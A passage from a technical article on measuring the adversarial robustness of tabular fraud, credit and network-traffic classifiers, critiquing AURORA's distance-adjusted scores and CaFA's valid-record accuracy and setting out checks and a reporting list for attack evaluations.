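where C is the number of categorical features. Here C is 2, so the categories account for 4 of the 4.03 in T. Once the distance exceeds T, each illegal category value adds a penalty of about 0.8. The adjustment factor A then depends on the excess distance, x:

```
x = max(0, D − T)

A = 1                      if x = 0
A = 1 − 0.9x / T           if 0 < x ≤ T
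A = T / [20(x − T/2)]      if x > T

adjusted rate = original rate × A
```

The last case is a simplified form of the published formula. For unconstrained HopSkipJump:

```
x = 147.22 − 4.03 = 143.19
A = 4.03 / [20 × (143.19 − 2.015)] = 0.00143
81.8% × 0.00143 = 0.12%
```

The factor in the formula keeps falling towards zero as the distance grows, although Silva's thesis, which describes an earlier version of AURORA, says it levels off near 0.1. With a floor of 0.1, the adjusted rate would have been about 8.2%.

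AURORA applies one factor, based on median distances, to the whole attack, so the 0.12% is not the share of records with a valid change. If 60% of the successful records are far from valid and 40% are valid, the median can come from the invalid ones, and the adjustment removes nearly all the successes. If the proportions are reversed, it may remove none. Counting the valid successes directly avoids both errors.

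The threshold can also be too high. Constrained HopSkipJump had a distance of 4.0, just under its threshold of 4.05, so it could switch both the protocol and the connection state without a penalty. AURORA's rules don't link these two columns, so an altered record could combine UDP, which has no connection resets, with the state for a reset connection.

Column scaling has an even larger effect. In an earlier test, Silva ran AURORA on 100 records with unscaled columns, one of which had a very large median, and the threshold was 1,277,308. Unconstrained HopSkipJump changed 76% of a CatBoost model's predictions at a distance of 802, and the adjustment did not change that rate. After the correction for types and categories, the attack changed only 5% of predictions. For a neural network trained on scaled columns, the threshold was 12.08, and the adjustment reduced the share of predictions changed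 by the same attack from 100% to 0.14%.

The threshold uses each column's median instead of its spread, so even the starting point of a column's scale affects it. A column of ages with a median of 41 adds 41 to the threshold, while the same information stored as birth years with a median of 1985 adds 1,985.

### Why invalid attacks give a higher score

AURORA's robustness score is

```
100 − (adjusted attack success rate
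       + adjusted misclassification rate
       + attack deterioration) / 3
```

Attack deterioration is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. AURORA doesn't adjust this metric for distance, because the metric combines results on original and altered records. The standard score averages each metric over all the attacks, while the worst-case score uses the most damaging attack for each metric. AURORA calls models with scores from 61 to 80 "robust" and those above 80 "very robust".

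The CatBoost model had a standard score of 83 with the unconstrained attacks and 65 with the constrained set. Its worst-case scores were 73 and 13. The unconstrained attacks changed more predictions, but the adjustment removed nearly all their successes, and a low success rate raises the score. Attack deterioration accounts for almost all the points the model lost with the unconstrained attacks. Since deterioration makes up only a third of the formula and is at most 100%, a model tested only with wildly invalid attacks can't score much below 67.

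The researchers warn against treating the unconstrained scores as absolute measures of robustness, and present the scores as an example of how a user might misjudge a model. A more sensible result for such a test would be "no valid attack completed", with no score.

Much of the difference between 83 and 65 comes from A2PM, which appears only in the constrained set. Recalculating the scores from the published rates shows how much they depend on which attacks are included:

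| Attacks included | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Three unconstrained attacks | 83 | 73 |
| Three constrained attacks and A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| Three constrained attacks only (recalculated) | 82 | 56 |
| Constrained attacks and A2PM, without ZOO (recalculated) | 54 | 13 |
| Constrained attacks, A2PM and four more that always fail (recalculated) | 83 | 13 |

Without A2PM, the two standard scores are almost equal. ZOO failed on every record, probably because its steps were too small for a tree model, and including it raised the average score from about 54 to 65. Four more attacks that failed on every record would raise it to 83, so a tester can get a better average by running attacks that don't work. Failed attacks don't raise the worst-case score, but that score still depends on having at least one attack that works.

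Enforcing the rules only after the attack probably raised the constrained scores as well. In the targeted run, constrained HopSkipJump changed 414 predictions, but only 356 of those records ended up in the target class. The other 58 ended up in a different class, and many more records returned to their original class.

The formula also counts much the same thing twice. When a model's original accuracy is close to 100%, as here, attack deterioration nearly equals the unadjusted misclassification rate. When fraud is rare, both can be close to zero even if the attack succeeds completely. If the attack on the 80 frauds from the earlier example were the bank's only test, the score would be 100 − (100 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 66, which AURORA would label "robust" even though the model misses every fraud.

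### Accuracy on valid records only

Discarding invalid records can create a different error, because the records that remain may not be typical. Yadav and colleagues used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which make predictions from a record's similarity to training records. They report accuracy after the attack only on altered records that obey the inferred rules. These are their results for kernel ridge regression, one kind of kernel machine, on the bank marketing data:

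| Budget | Before the attack | After the attack | After the solver's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.7% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| 0.03 | 89.7% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.075 | 89.7% | 91.9% | 85.9% |

Before the repair, accuracy appears to rise as the attack gets stronger. This is probably because the rule check removed many of the records that fooled the model, and the remaining records were easier to classify.

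Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 records. An attack on all 1,000 produces only 200 valid records, and the model is right on 184 of them, so its accuracy on valid records is 92%. If the model already got 6 of the other 16 wrong before the attack, the attack achieved 10 valid successes. That is 1.1% of the 900 records the model originally got right. The 92% suggests that the model improved from its original 90%, while the 1.1% reflects that the attack did a little damage and mostly failed to produce valid records.

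The selection also makes models hard to compare, since each model's accuracy is measured on a different group of records. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank data. That may be true, but a fairer test would compare valid successes on records that every model originally classified correctly. Even in their figures, kernel ridge regression did worse than the neural network on repaired phishing records at the two smaller budgets.

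### Telling a robust model from a broken attack

A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack doesn't work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist of common mistakes, but describes the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes six measurements that detect failures automatically from how a gradient attack's search progresses. Attacks on tree ensembles need other checks.

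A tester can check an attack by first running it with no frozen columns and no limit on the size of the change. The attacker could then replace a rejected application with one that the bank has already accepted, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it doesn't, the search or the code is faulty. Once it does, the tester can restore the limits one at a time to see which of them stops the attack. A lower success rate at that point may reflect a real restriction on the attacker.

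A tester can check an attack by running it on a model with a known weakness. For instance, the tester can turn the earlier HopSkipJump example into a toy model that rejects loans above 5,000 and ignores every other column. Given an application for 8,000, a working attack that minimises the change should return a loan close to 5,000 and leave the other columns nearly unchanged. The toy model's score jumps suddenly, like a tree's, so the test also exposes a finite-difference step that is too small.

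Comparing an attack with random noise within the same budget shows how much the attack's search contributes. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for three models of network traffic, attacked through a neural-network surrogate, using only records that each model had classified correctly. For one pretrained model, TabICL, the attack's success rate on one data set was 35.1 percentage points higher than the noise's at a budget of 0.05, but only 0.6 points higher at 0.50. At the larger budget, the model was fragile, but the search contributed almost nothing. If the attack and the noise both fail, the result is much less informative, because the model may be robust or the search may be broken.

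Their altered records did not have to obey rules on column types or relationships. A bank should apply the same corrections to the random changes as to the attack's output. Otherwise, the comparison also measures the effect of the corrections.

Nassiri and colleagues ran two further checks. They submitted an unchanged record twice to each model and got the same prediction both times, so random variation in the model's output didn't explain the successful attacks. They also found that the surrogates agreed with the real models on about 98% to 99% of unaltered records. This second check is limited because a surrogate can agree with the real model on unaltered records and still be wrong about the altered ones.

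**A robustness score should draw on several kinds of attack.** In an image experiment by Yadav and colleagues, one classifier had an accuracy of 84.6% under PGD but 30.1% under SPSA at the same budget. SPSA estimates a gradient by changing all the inputs at random and comparing the model's loss. PGD was stronger on most of the other models, so neither attack was enough by itself.

The tester should combine the attack results record by record, counting the model as fooled on a record if any attack succeeds. Suppose that, out of 100 records, one attack succeeds on records 1 to 40 and another on records 31 to 70. Each has a success rate of 40%, but together they fool the model on 70% of the records. The average and the higher of the two rates are both 40%, which understates the model's weakness.

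One way to check an attack is to give it an easier goal. An attack that can aim for any wrong class should succeed at least as often as one that must reach a particular class. In the AURORA test, however, unconstrained BoundaryAttack changed 68.8% of predictions with a free choice of class and 73.7% with a fixed target. The researchers suggest that the fixed class may have been easier to aim for. But every success with the fixed target would also have counted with the free choice, so the free search must have missed some possible changes.

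**Inspecting the altered records.** Column minimums and maximums would have revealed the value of 247,739 immediately. Running time can also indicate a problem. ZOO, which changed nothing, took about two seconds on the 1,000 records, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. Reading a few altered records next to the originals, in their original units, can reveal problems that no written rule covers.

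### What to report

A report on a fraud or credit model should include:

- **Records attacked:** the number of risky records in the test set, and how many the model flagged correctly at τ before the attack.
- **Performance before and after:** recall and precision at τ, PR-AUC, and whether the attack changed genuine records as well as risky ones.
- **Valid successes:** the count and its share of the correctly flagged records, with separate counts for invalid results, unchanged records and runs that crashed.
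- **Rules:** the types, ranges, relationships and frozen columns, and whether the attack enforced them during the search or afterwards.
- **Size of the changes:** the valid success rate at several limits, the scaling and distance measure, and the attacker's cost in money where the tester can estimate it.
- **Search effort:** queries per record, including those for starting records and surrogates, and the maximum that the tester allowed.
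- **Each attack:** its software version, settings, random seeds and separate result, followed by the share of records on which at least one attack succeeded.
- **Checks:** the results without limits, on the toy model and with random changes.
- **Examples:** several successful and failed records beside their originals.
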